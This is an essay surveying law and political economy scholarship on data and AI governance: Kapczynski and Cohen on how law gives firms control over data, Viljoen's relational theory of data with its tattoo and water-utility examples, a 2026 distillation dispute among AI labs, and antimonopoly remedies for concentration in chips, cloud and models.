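# The Law and Political Economy Approach to AI and Data Governance

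## How law gives firms power over data

Law and political economy (LPE) is a school of legal scholarship that studies how law creates and distributes economic power, and how citizens could make that power more democratic. Most of its members are American law professors and their students. It began in spring 2017 as a seminar that Amy Kapczynski taught at Yale Law School. According to the LPE Project's *Origins of the Blog*, her students wanted critiques that could respond to the 2016 election, economic inequality and the rise of neoliberalism, roughly the view that markets should order as much of social life as possible. Seventeen students came to the first class (The New Journal, 2021), and the group launched a blog later in 2017. A larger LPE Project followed, with money from the Hewlett Foundation and four faculty directors from Yale, Columbia and Brooklyn law schools, according to its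 *Announcing the New Law and Political Economy Project*.

These scholars oppose the habit of judging law by its efficiency. Grewal, Kapczynski and Britton-Purdy, in *Toward a Manifesto* (2017), complain that for decades scholars of contract, antitrust and intellectual property have treated efficiency as a neutral value. In this technical sense, a rule is an improvement if the winners gain enough, usually measured in money, to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do. Kapczynski, in *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), gives the example of a city deciding where to put a park. If the city measures value by willingness to pay, the park goes to the rich neighbourhood, and any compensation for everyone else is left to the political system.

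*Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework* (2020), the school's founding article, by Britton-Purdy, Grewal and colleagues, calls the result the "Twentieth-Century Synthesis". Lawyers in the fields that are supposedly about the market ask about efficiency. Constitutional lawyers ask about coercion and equality, but mostly about coercion by the state, so their field also leaves out economic power. As a result, no part of the law school is responsible for studying how wealth and political power reinforce each other. Britton-Purdy and his co-authors acknowledge that they are generalizing and expect counterexamples to everything they say.

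Law and political economy scholars start from the idea that law makes markets. The idea goes back to the legal realists of the early twentieth century, and Kapczynski takes it from one of them, Robert Hale. Hale observed that in any exchange, each side threatens to withhold what it owns unless the other meets its terms. These threats work only because the law backs them, so changing the rules about who owns what changes who can threaten whom. There is therefore no natural market for the state to stay out of, and a legislature that rewrites the rules is revising earlier legal choices.

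### Informational capitalism and the dispute with Zuboff

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, applied this way of thinking to the data economy in her book *Between Truth and Power* (2019). The book is about informational capitalism, an economy in which profit depends on gathering, processing and controlling information. Cohen takes the term from the sociologist Manuel Castells. In her own definition, which Mireille Hildebrandt quotes in Jotwell (2020), market actors use knowledge, culture and networked technology to extract surplus value, including consumer surplus, the difference between what a buyer would have paid and what the buyer does pay.

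Cohen traces three changes behind this economy. First, law gave firms more property, or something like property, in intangible things. Second, labour, land and finance became streams of data. Uber, for example, breaks work into tracked tasks, and lenders turn mortgages into securities that trade instantly. Third, exchange moved onto platforms. She defines platforms as points in a network that buyers and sellers have to pass through, which lets the owner exert control. The definition covers drug companies and Hollywood as well as Google.

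Kapczynski contrasts this account with a much more famous one, Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which describes firms that claim human experience as free raw material, turn it into predictions of behaviour, and try to steer that behaviour. Kapczynski grants that Zuboff describes the business models superbly, but doubts that the steering works as well as the firms tell their investors. In the most significant study claiming an effect for this kind of advertising, advertisers had to target about 7,700 people to get one additional purchase. She adds that there are few studies and that the techniques will improve.

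One of Kapczynski's main objections is that Zuboff worries so much about individual autonomy that she nearly ignores monopoly, labour and inequality. Zuboff mentions only in passing Amazon's power over its workers and over the merchants whose sales it monitors while competing with them. She treats Apple's record on wages and taxes just as briefly, because Apple is her model of a better capitalism. Kapczynski also objects that Zuboff's "we" hides who gets hurt. She is more concerned about disabled people who lose support because of an automated program, or defendants facing a flawed bail algorithm, than about teenagers absorbed in Instagram. She also suspects that firms want data more to work out the most each customer will pay than to modify behaviour.

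Kapczynski's other objection is the one that matters for the rest of LPE's work on data. Zuboff says that surveillance capitalism thrives on lawlessness. Kapczynski replies that Google and Facebook depend on law throughout their operations, and that readers who believe otherwise will look for the remedy in outrage rather than in the particular statutes and doctrines where it lies.

### Control without ownership

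Under intellectual property law, nobody owns data. Copyright does not cover facts, and since *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) it has protected compilations of facts only for their original selection or arrangement. Patent law excludes algorithms as such, and arguably the patterns that machine learning finds. Yet Google controls its data as securely as it controls its buildings. Kapczynski, drawing much of her explanation from Cohen's work, argues that several weaker bodies of law together have the same effect as property rights.

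Firms' power over data begins with collection, which depends on rules written by courts and agencies that let the first comer seize an asset. One of the cases Kapczynski rereads is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). Doctors treating John Moore for leukaemia took cells from him during surgery he had consented to. Without his knowledge, the cells became the source of a patented cell line for making proteins potentially worth billions of dollars. California's Supreme Court refused to treat this as a taking of his property, reasoning that a ruling in his favour might destroy the incentive for medical research. Kapczynski points out that the cells stayed in commerce and that Moore was the one person who could not profit from them, although commentators sometimes read the decision as keeping the body out of commerce.

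Other decisions did the same for ordinary personal information. In *Nader v. General Motors* (1970), New York's highest court held that gathering public data about a person does not violate the privacy tort of intrusion. The Federal Trade Commission accepted data harvesting wherever a company could show notice and consent, even when the privacy statement was extremely long. Privacy law is unusually strict in medicine, but the federal health privacy statute does not limit the exchange of records once the holder has removed identifying details. The drug company Roche bought Flatiron Health, which pools patient records, for $1.9 billion.

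Cohen compares this free-for-all to the public domain in copyright. Aufderheide (2019), a communications scholar who reviewed the book, reasonably thinks the comparison is imperfect. Felix the Cat stays in the public domain however many T-shirts carry his picture, whereas personal data is free only at the moment of capture. After that, outsiders have to contract for it.

Firms keep the data they have taken through both technical control and contract. The data sits on their own servers, and a driver or passenger learns very little about Uber's algorithms by using Uber. Unlike property rights, which bind everyone, a contract binds only those who agree to it. Platforms can largely overcome this limit because almost everyone who wants to reach the data has to go through the platform and accept its terms. Kapczynski argues that platforms could not have gained this power if contract law had not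 changed to uphold "click-wrap" agreements, which users accept by clicking a button. She finds this point missing in Cohen.

Trade secret law protects much of what contracts do not. In 1939 the standard American definition of a trade secret required a process or device in continuous business use. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979 dropped that requirement and extended protection to negative results, such as expensive research showing that a method fails. By 2016, when Congress added a federal statute, almost any commercially valuable information could qualify if its holder took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Kapczynski attributes the expansion partly to corporate efforts to protect data, though she concedes that nobody has yet written the full history.

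The last element is computer misuse law. Kapczynski wrote in 2020 that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made some breaches of a website's terms a crime, which greatly strengthened those terms. The Supreme Court has since read the statute more narrowly, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Sokhansanj explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that an ordinary breach of terms now generally doesn't violate the statute. Getting around a block or using someone else's credentials still may.

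An outsider who wants Facebook's data about its users cannot reach the servers. If she buys advertising, Facebook will target her ads without showing her who receives them. If she opens an account and starts collecting data, she breaches terms that may forbid even academic research. If an employee passes her the files, both of them risk liability under trade secret law. Facebook never has to prove that it owns the data. Kapczynski therefore calls the lawyers' refrain that there is no property in data "formally true but practically false". She thinks it also follows that data is a product of social relations rather than a resource that already exists, like oil. Salomé Viljoen later built a theory on this idea.

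### Encasement

Kapczynski's most original contribution concerns the legal rules that make it harder for legislatures to undo the power over data that law has given firms. She calls this encasement, the use of law to protect a market order from change by democratic majorities. The term comes from the historian Quinn Slobodian, who used it to describe how neoliberal thinkers wanted states to shield markets from voters. Cohen touches on all the doctrines involved but doesn't treat them as one phenomenon.

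The oldest is takings law, the constitutional requirement that government pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, but that the government owed compensation only where it had expressly promised secrecy and then published the data. Lower courts went further. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients to state regulators, who could publish them if public health might benefit. Companies have since used the same reasoning against laws requiring disclosure of fracking chemicals, the workings of voting machines and the prices of medicines. Kapczynski expects Google, Facebook and Palantir to make the same argument about algorithms.

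Firms can also use free speech law to resist regulation. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), on the buying and selling of data, is one of several Supreme Court decisions that Kapczynski blames for turning the First Amendment against commercial regulation. A federal court had already ruled in 2003 that Google's search rankings were protected opinions, in a suit by a website called Search King that accused Google of maliciously demoting it. Other courts have held that software itself is speech. Kapczynski remarks that, by that logic, Volkswagen could challenge an order to repair the code in its polluting diesel cars as unconstitutional. Her own test is whether the speech helps people govern themselves. She thinks a program that runs anti-lock brakes clearly fails this test, but considers search rankings a closer case.

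Trade agreements set some rules that no national legislature can change alone. The intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization requires members to grant patents of at least twenty years and to allow copyright in software. The newer agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars its members from restricting cross-border transfers of information for business, except through measures necessary to a legitimate public policy. It also bars them from requiring companies to keep their computers in the country. Canada had required local storage for some sensitive records, including health data, to make it easier to apply Canadian law to them.

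The evidence for these three forms of encasement is uneven. The treaty rules are existing law, but much of the material on takings and speech consists of arguments that companies have made, some of which no court has ruled on. For example, Apple argued that an order to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone would compel it to speak, and the FBI then dropped the request. Kapczynski shows that firms use these legal tools, but not how often a data law has failed because of them.

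Kapczynski openly acknowledges that some of the legal arguments firms now rely on came from a movement she belonged to. In the 1990s and 2000s, this movement for open access, free software and the public domain fought what it saw as excessive intellectual property. Its members argued that code was speech, that government should leave internet intermediaries alone, and that nobody should own data. These positions suited Google. Cohen also belonged to the movement and was a lead author of a professors' brief in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of the cases in which a court went on to treat software as speech. Kapczynski writes that the movement's ideas "helped consolidate, or at least have not adequately contested," the new private power. These two claims differ considerably, and she does not choose between them. She also asks whether events could have gone otherwise, but leaves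 the question open.

### A test: the distillation dispute

A 2026 dispute among AI companies offers a test of the account on facts it was not developed to explain. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of the company's terms of service. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million more, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic itself calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method". LPE scholars do not appear to have written about the dispute, so applying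 Kapczynski's argument to it extends her work and should not be credited to her.

The legal position on distillation looks much like the one she describes for data. Nobody owns a model's outputs, but developers still claim a right to decide who may learn from them. Sokhansanj argues that copyright fails because a model cannot be an author and distillation does not copy the developer's code, that patents fit badly, and that trade secrecy is a stretch when any account holder can get the supposed secret by asking. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, also finds copyright infringement unlikely. That leaves contract, which Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls "the real battleground". American courts have enforced such terms before. Legallayer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* cites *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, where a licence could restrict the use of data that copyright alone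 would have left free. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, likewise thinks that the stakes depend on how the distiller got access and on what terms.

Sokhansanj notes that the developers trained their models on the commons of human knowledge and improve them with their users' data, which also recalls Cohen's public domain. The developers got this material free, but they set conditions on the use of what their models produce.

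Contract and technical control approximate property only where a firm can make money without disclosing what it wants to protect. Google can sell advertising without handing over its data, but a company that sells access to a model has to hand over outputs, because they are the product. Its contract gives it little protection against a customer using a false name in another country, and none against a third party who obtains the outputs later and never agreed to any terms. Kapczynski's account needs to be amended to include this limit, because its examples mostly involve firms that can avoid disclosure, and so make contract and technical control look like a stronger substitute for property than they are.

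The developers and their allies then turned to the state, which is closer to what LPE scholars would expect. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum on distillation, and a House committee advanced a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Sokhansanj warns that defining distillation as theft would create "quasi-IP rights" in model outputs and help to concentrate the industry further. He wants the government to pursue fraudulent accounts instead. Anthropic argues for action on security grounds, because a distilled copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Sokhansanj answers that no one yet knows how much distillation contributes. For example, DeepSeek, among the strongest Chinese developers, accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, compared with 13 million for MiniMax. His arguments are ordinary ones about competition and evidence,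 and do not draw on LPE. The LPE account adds a reason to see this debate, nominally about theft, as involving a choice about property.

### The missing remedy

Aufderheide's more serious complaint about Cohen's book is that it proposes so little action. Cohen looks to social movements to demand new institutions, as labour movements did after the industrial revolution, but she leaves the specifics vague and warns that whatever the movements achieve will be compromised. Aufderheide finds this bleaker than the facts support, citing patchy Chinese censorship and the poorly matched ads everyone sees daily as signs that the system has weak points. She prefers Nicolas Suzor's *Lawless* (2019), which at least sets out an agenda for protecting rights on platforms. The charge is awkward for a school that holds that politics can remake markets, and Cohen seems not to have answered it in print.

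Kapczynski's review partly answers the question by listing the doctrines that create firms' power, since each is a place to intervene. A legislature could, for example, narrow the definition of a trade secret or refuse to enforce terms that forbid research. However, she offers no programme, and says that no single law will democratise this power because no single law created it. Hildebrandt makes the more concrete suggestion of changing the law and the technology together. Her model is the requirement in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation that firms build data protection into the design of their systems.

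Any such programme would also have to address the danger that extensive state control over surveillance businesses could itself threaten liberty and democratic stability. *Economies of Surveillance*, a review of Zuboff in the *Harvard Law Review*, raises this objection against her. Kapczynski wants public power strong enough to govern private power, but she says much less about what would restrain public power.

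## Data as a relation between people

Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gives the fullest treatment of Kapczynski's point that data is a product of social relations. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) starts from data governance, the law and institutions that decide how organisations collect, process and use data about people. Between 2018 and 2020, members of the US Congress proposed nine comprehensive privacy laws, and legislators in 28 states introduced 42 bills, by Jotwell's count. Viljoen thinks such reforms mostly start in the wrong place, because they ask what a company owes to the person whose data it takes.

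She argues that firms collect data mainly to learn about populations, rather than about the particular person who supplies it. They then apply what they learn from some people to others who share the relevant feature. Because the people who supplied the data cannot consent on behalf of those others, she concludes that decisions about data need to be made collectively and democratically, with some standing for everyone affected.

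Part of Viljoen's evidence about firms' motives is financial. Google earned $134.81 billion of its $160.74 billion revenue in 2019 from advertising, which depends on predicting how kinds of people will behave. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because advertisers also pay for what Google knows about the individual who sees the ad, and Viljoen grants that data about a person still has value for what it reveals about them. Her technical evidence is better. A machine-learning model's performance depends heavily on how much good data its developer has, while any one person's data adds almost nothing. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected data directly from 270,000 people who had downloaded an app, obtained about 87 million Facebook profiles through them, and used those profiles to train a program that aimed political advertisements at other Facebook users.

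### Adam and Ben

In 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to images of thousands of tattoos on prisoners and arrested people, so that they could develop software to recognise them. Viljoen builds her main example on this report. She imagines a company, TattooView AI, that sells the police a tool for spotting gang tattoos. Officers photograph Adam's tattoo while he is in custody, the company uses the image to build its tool, and the police use the tool to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. The usual criticism from privacy lawyers works tolerably well here. Adam had no choice about the photograph. If the law gave him a right to refuse, he would probably use it, and that would protect Ben too. (Strictly, it would protect Ben only if other people with the tattoo also refused.)

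In the second version, TattooView AI gets its images by buying TattooID, a social platform for tattoo enthusiasts. Adam, a former gang member who regrets his time in the gang, has posted his tattoo there and tagged it as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. He has consented and approves of the result. The police still detain Ben, and stronger rights for Adam would not help Ben, because Adam has no complaint.

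Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and TattooView AI a vertical data relation. This kind of relation links a person to the organisation that collects their data, and contract and privacy law govern it. The relation between Adam and Ben is a horizontal data relation, which links people whose data an organisation collects to others who share a feature with them and are affected as a result. The vertical relation changes from coercion to consent between the two versions of the story, but the horizontal relation stays the same.

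The horizontal relation connects two populations: everyone who supplies images of the tattoo, and everyone on whom the police use those images. It makes no difference to Ben whether the picture came from Adam or a stranger. He has an interest in what the first population as a whole supplies and in what the police do with it. In *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, a short version for the LPE Project's blog, Viljoen gives a more familiar example. A customer who sends a sample to the genetic testing company 23andMe also reveals something about every biological relative, whether or not those relatives approve.

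Viljoen agrees that data collection produces what an economist might call externalities, costs that a transaction imposes on people outside it, but thinks the word is misleading. A factory owner would probably eliminate pollution if doing so were free, whereas a data company would want to keep its ability to infer things about Ben, since its data's value comes from relating people to one another.

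She is right about the motive, but that does not refute the economist. A tax on smoke works whether or not the factory wants the smoke, and a legislature could likewise tax or forbid the inference about Ben. Her reply does show that nobody should expect a cheap filter to remove the harm and leave the product intact.

Viljoen also resists the word "externality" because it hides differences in kind between harms. Alice installs an Amazon Ring, a doorbell with a camera, and joins an app that shares crime alerts with neighbours and the local police. Her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, are not parties to Alice's deal with Amazon, and both may benefit from having their porches watched. But Cara runs a greater risk that an alert will end in violence against her. One could count this risk as a larger externality, but Viljoen wants the law to treat it as a separate wrong,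 because the camera now helps sustain racial hierarchy.

### Data as property and data as part of the person

The reforms that Viljoen rejects as insufficient would both strengthen Adam's position. Some reformers want to treat data as property or as paid labour, in the hope of spreading the wealth of the digital economy more widely. Andrew Yang included a right to own one's data in his presidential platform and later launched a project to make companies such as Facebook and Google pay users a "data dividend". The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl want a labour market for data.

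Viljoen doubts that payment would achieve even that. One person's data is nearly worthless alone, so a lone seller has little to bargain with, and the pressure to sell would be greatest on people who most need the money. Sellers also cannot know how their data will be used. People who tagged photographs of their friends in 2009, for example, could not have foreseen that companies would use the photographs a decade later to build facial recognition for the police. She is less doubtful that a system of tiny payments could work in practice, because online advertising exchanges already handle transactions on a similar scale.

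Other reformers treat data as an extension of the person and would protect it with rights that nobody can sign away. Zuboff's criticism of the data economy fits this view, as do large parts of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people rights to see, correct and erase data about themselves. Such rights might let Adam object if the police used his picture against him, but they would not stop the police from using it against Ben.

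This slightly understates what European law does. Once the police photograph Ben's own tattoo and run it through the tool, they process data about him, and he has rights in that data. But he has no say in how TattooView AI built the tool. The regulation also imposes duties on companies regardless of what individuals choose, and consent is only one of six lawful grounds for processing. Viljoen notes both points and says scholars still dispute how far these duties go beyond protecting individuals.

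The two reforms also conflict. Paying people for their data allows the trade in private life that defenders of dignity object to, while rights that nobody can sell do nothing to redistribute wealth. Viljoen proposes a different standard, under which datafication, or turning information about people into a commodity, is wrongful when it creates or deepens unequal social relations, whether through exploitation or the oppression of a group.

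US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, bought location data from a company called Venntel, which got it from millions of phones through apps such as games and weather apps. The owners may all have had equally poor chances to consent, but only people whom officers might take for undocumented immigrants faced a serious risk of arrest. Viljoen's standard treats that risk as a separate wrong. It also explains why some data is more sensitive. Information about early pregnancy matters more than a list of redheads who like cats, because no society has built a system of domination around that group.

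People will disagree about how to apply the standard. Viljoen never says whether Ben belongs to a gang, and Adam, who knows something about gangs, thinks detaining people like Ben is a good use of his own picture. A reader who sides with Adam will see ordinary policing where Viljoen sees domination of a group that police define partly by race, class and language. Viljoen's case for democracy depends as much on the need to settle such disagreements as on any fact about data.

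### Watercorp and Waterorg

Viljoen compares two organisations that collect identical data. Watercorp, a company, records every time a household boils a kettle, waters its herbs or brushes its teeth, and can reconstruct the household's day from these records. It might use them to help people save water. It might also charge more at peak hours, steer people towards a client's bottled drinks, or sell what it learns to insurers and employers. Waterorg, the public water authority of a drought-prone municipality, records the same things to reduce consumption and share water fairly as it becomes scarce. The driest districts are also the poorest and have more minority residents.

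Under tests of consent or payment, Waterorg's and Watercorp's data collection are both acceptable if the households agreed or received a fair price, and both wrongful otherwise. Viljoen distinguishes them by who decides what the data is used for. Residents have some say over Waterorg through local democracy, and the constitution limits what it may do to any one of them. Watercorp's customers can hope at most to be paid or to opt out.

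One resident, Cate, fears that Waterorg will use the data against her. Even if the law lets her refuse, Waterorg can still estimate her habits from households of the same size in the same neighbourhood. It will make policy for her on that basis, so her refusal changes nothing she cares about. If many residents refuse, the estimates get worse, which mainly harms the poor districts that most need a fair plan. Cate's real interest is in what Waterorg does with everybody's records, so only a decision that covers all of them can satisfy it.

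Viljoen concludes that Waterorg's data collection could be legitimate even if it were compulsory, so long as the people affected have a real say in its purposes and conditions. Cate could take part in those decisions even if she didn't get the outcome she wanted. Viljoen points out that governments already compel people to disclose a great deal and could not function without the information that tax authorities collect.

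This argument moves too quickly from compelling some households to compelling all of them. If Waterorg can infer Cate's habits from her neighbours, a well-chosen sample might serve it as well as a record of every household. Volunteers would make a poor sample, because people who refuse may use water differently, so there is a case for compelling some households, but that is a much smaller power. Viljoen's parallel with the pandemic has the same weakness. She mentions a target of 60 per cent of the population for contact-tracing apps, and in the same footnote cites an article arguing that the apps work at far lower levels of uptake.

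### Which public, and who restrains it

Viljoen lists the choice of the relevant public among the core questions of democratic data governance, but she does not answer it. The choice is easy for a town's water supply, because the people who supply the data, drink the water and vote are nearly the same. It is harder for TattooID, which might have users all over the world while the police of a single city use the tool.

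Viljoen offers several models for governing data. Andrea Nahles, a former leader of Germany's Social Democrats, proposed that technology companies should hold data for a limited period, much as drug companies hold patents, before it passes to a public trust. Barcelona has set up a civic data trust. Labour activists are collecting workers' own data to document wage theft and safety violations. Viljoen is less enthusiastic about private trusts that pool the rights of the people who supply data, because these usually leave out other people affected by how the data is used.

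Even after a fair debate, a majority could vote to use tattoo images against people like Ben. Viljoen uses "democracy" to mean both a way of making decisions and a standard of equality, which she takes partly from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. By that standard, the vote would be undemocratic no matter how many people took part. She asks how to balance fair recognition for everyone with special concern for minorities, but gives no rule for doing it. Courts or outright bans would presumably have to provide some of the protection for minorities.

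Kapczynski left open what would restrain public power, and the question is more pressing for Viljoen, whose theory permits compulsory data collection. Viljoen accepts that collection by the state always carries a risk of oppression, but she replies in part that leaving data with companies does not keep it from the state. ICE bought location records from Venntel, when it might have needed a warrant under *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) to demand them directly from phone carriers or app companies. She also points to census bureaus and public libraries, which have long worked under strict limits on purpose and confidentiality. Where people trust neither companies nor the government, she suggests collectives of peers, citing a Mozilla survey, though the organisations surveyed were themselves developing such alternatives.

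Parsons and Viljoen (2024) argue in *Valuing Social Data* that privacy lawyers have worried so much about the state's power over data that they neglect the same power in private hands. For example, Los Angeles required e-scooter companies to hand over location data, partly to check that they were serving all neighbourhoods fairly. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the city, although Uber and Lime already had the data and could connect it to named customers more easily than the city.

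Events since then have strengthened the case for worrying about the state. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to share and consolidate their unclassified records. The next month the Internal Revenue Service, one of Viljoen's examples of necessary public data collection, agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of some people they wanted to deport. An elected government made both decisions, so elections are not enough of a safeguard. Viljoen's condition is stricter because it requires standing for the people affected, who include undocumented immigrants who file taxes but cannot vote. But she does not say which institution would enforce the condition against a government that ignores it.

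Her scheme would keep some individual rights but not a general power to refuse. People would still have a right against being singled out from data meant to describe a population, and rights over unique biometric identifiers such as fingerprints. A gang tattoo might not qualify, since police care about it because several people have it.

Viljoen defends this with the case of Amy, who is in early pregnancy and wants to keep it private. An employer could learn of it from Amy's fertility app, or from a service that compares her with people known to be pregnant and estimates a 95 per cent probability that she is too. The intrusion is the same in both cases. The law would have to restrict pregnancy data as a category to protect Amy, but other women want to share such data to use the app. Even someone who cares only about dignity therefore needs a way to weigh one person's dignity against another's.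 A defender of individual rights could still answer that some refusals deserve respect even when they achieve nothing, as is often the case with conscientious objection.

### Prediction value

Parsons and Viljoen's 2024 article is mainly about why firms want so much data. They argue that data has prediction value, meaning that firms can use it to infer or predict things about people and act on the result. For example, Becca has never used a pregnancy app, but her viewing, movement and shopping have changed in the same ways as those of women who do. A diaper company that infers she is pregnant can send her a coupon, and an employer's hiring program may mark her as an expensive risk. Prediction value differs from exchange value, the price something fetches in a market, and firms do not always turn prediction value into exchange value.

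Parsons and Viljoen, in *Towards a Legal Understanding of Social Data*, describe how firms profit from data. Some sell it, or sell advertisers access to the people most likely to buy. Others use it to improve their business, as when a lender predicts defaults partly from how often borrowers let their phone batteries die. Firms can also use data's prediction value to gain power without selling anything. In cities where it was operating illegally, Uber used location and user data to hide its cars from civil servants and around city halls. This gave it time to win over riders and drivers who would then resist regulation.

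Tax law mostly applies to value only once someone has turned it into money, so it misses much of this value. Parsons and Viljoen think their account supports taxing digital companies in the countries where their users live, and taxing wealth as well as income. Privacy law regulates how firms obtain data but not why they want it. Borrowing a comparison from Cohen, Parsons and Viljoen argue that even good rules for planting and harvesting corn cannot govern the market in corn futures. They suggest licences that would require firms to state their purposes before collecting data, and rules against hoarding data to impress investors. These measures would change the purpose of privacy law. *Social Data’s Role in Law and Political Economy* (Viljoen, 2025), a chapter that draws this scholarship together, covers such changes.

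The distinction between the two kinds of value also shows where there is too little data. A firm can make money more easily from data about a person's taste in shoes than from residents' measurements of local rainfall, though those measurements would help predict floods. This usefully corrects the assumption, common among privacy scholars, that collecting less data is always better.

Parsons and Viljoen acknowledge that they don't explain when using prediction value is wrongful, so that explanation still has to come from the 2021 standard. They also concede that firms exaggerate how well they predict, as Kapczynski suspected. The problem remains even when predictions are poor, because an employer can reject Becca based on a wrong guess. Parsons and Viljoen are sometimes too ready to see surveillance. They count nine of the twelve largest companies of 2023 as data-intensive, and name Nvidia,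 which mainly sells chips, among those widely known for surveillance.

AI developers train models on vast amounts of people's writing and of data about people. Solow-Niederman (2026), a law professor at George Washington University, treats the avoidance of disclosure or oversight of training data as a sign that law is failing to constrain power. Viljoen's theory, published before ChatGPT existed, only partly applies to this kind of training. A novelist who withdraws her books from a training set hardly changes the model, just as Cate's refusal hardly changes the water plan. A licence fee would pay the novelist but would not help job applicants whom an employer later uses the model to rank. However, the police detained Ben because he had something in common with Adam, whereas an applicant may have nothing in particular in common with the novelist. The horizontal relation therefore explains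 much less about who gets hurt and why for a general-purpose model than it does in the tattoo case.

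## Who owns and controls AI

LPE scholars writing about general-purpose models have focused more on who owns the equipment needed to make AI than on the people behind the data. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) describe the AI supply chain as a "stack" of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They argue that a few companies dominate the lower layers and will probably continue to, and that government should regulate these companies much as it once regulated railways and telephone networks. They present the article as a contribution to utility law and, "perhaps indirectly", to LPE.

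### The AI stack

Chips are the most concentrated layer. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the photolithography machines needed for the smallest chips, and it charges up to $200 million for each. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (TSMC) had 58.5 per cent of contract chipmaking in 2022 and about 70 per cent in 2025, according to estimates by the research firm TrendForce for the later year. Nvidia designs the processors on which developers train most models, and estimates from 2023 put its share of the AI chip market between 80 and 95 per cent. Its large customers are trying to depend on it less. Google designs its own chips, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them.

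Companies at this layer can decide who gets scarce supplies. TSMC put Apple ahead of other customers during the 2021 chip shortage. Nvidia reportedly prefers not to give large allocations to companies trying to compete with it.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the data centres where developers train and run models. The research firm Synergy put their shares of the cloud market at 29, 20 and 13 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Narechania and Sitaraman give several reasons to expect few rivals. Data centres are enormously expensive, and customers who leave may have to rewrite their software and pay "egress fees" to take their data with them. Some businesses said that even a 20 per cent discount would not persuade them to move. Programmers also learn the most popular system, which makes it more popular still. The cost of entry has kept rising. Reuters reported in *Bank of England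 sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

The model layer is more contested. Narechania and Sitaraman expected some fields, perhaps many, to end up with only one or a few foundation models (general models that other developers adapt). Training is expensive, good data is getting harder to obtain, and the developer of a model with many users can use their queries to improve it and attract more users. So far, no single winner has emerged. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model just behind Anthropic's (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). Google, Meta and several Chinese companies also develop large models.

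Applications are the most open layer, since a small company can build on someone else's model. But its supplier may then compete with it. By December 2026, OpenAI and Meta were both selling personal agents that act on a user's behalf, in competition with a start-up called Instinct, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*.

### Four remedies for one cloud company

Suppose a small company trains a language model on computers rented from Google and sells it to compete with Google's Gemini. Google could charge the company more than it charges its own developers, give Gemini the newest chips first, or bundle Gemini with its other products. Sitaraman gives a similar example in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, a short restatement for the LPE Project's blog.

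American antitrust law would probably not help the small company. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that AT&T sold them wholesale access at a high price while selling its own retail service at a low one. The Supreme Court held that because AT&T had no duty to deal with them, it had no duty to set prices that let them compete. Antitrust cases also take years and deal with one company at a time. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore prefer rules that apply before any harm occurs.

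The most drastic remedy is structural separation, which would forbid Google from owning both its cloud business and Gemini. Congress did something similar in 1906, when the Hepburn Act barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. A regulator can enforce such a rule fairly easily, because it only has to check what businesses a company is in. The drawback is that separation gives up any real benefit of running the layers together. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that combining chips and cloud computing may have such benefits, and would not separate those two for now.

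Equal-access rules would let Google keep both businesses if it published its prices and treated the small company as it treats Gemini. These rules are harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to examine which chips each customer gets and how long it waits for them, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. Equal prices alone would not be enough. If Google charged everyone a very high price, the money Gemini paid would stay within Google, while the small company would lose what it paid. Regulators have therefore often combined equal access with price limits.

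Interoperability rules would require Google to make it easy for customers to leave. The small company could move its model to Amazon without rewriting its software or paying to retrieve its data, much as telephone customers can keep their number when they change provider. But Amazon and Microsoft also have their own models, so the company might face a similar conflict of interest with its new provider.

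The last remedy is a public option, a service the government provides alongside private ones. If the government rented out computing at a set price, the small company would have a supplier with no AI model of its own to favour, and Google would have some reason to keep its prices down. Narechania and Sitaraman claim only that this would increase competition "marginally".

Governments have adopted some of these proposals. The European Union's Data Act has required cloud providers to remove obstacles to customers switching providers since September 2025, and bans switching charges from January 2027. Public computing exists on a modest scale. Britain opened a supercomputer for AI research, Isambard-AI, in 2025, and Japan's government began work in 2023 on one meant to serve AI companies as well. The United States has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource since 2024, but it relies partly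 on computing contributed by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Narechania and Sitaraman had warned that such a scheme could entrench the companies it was supposed to offer an alternative to.

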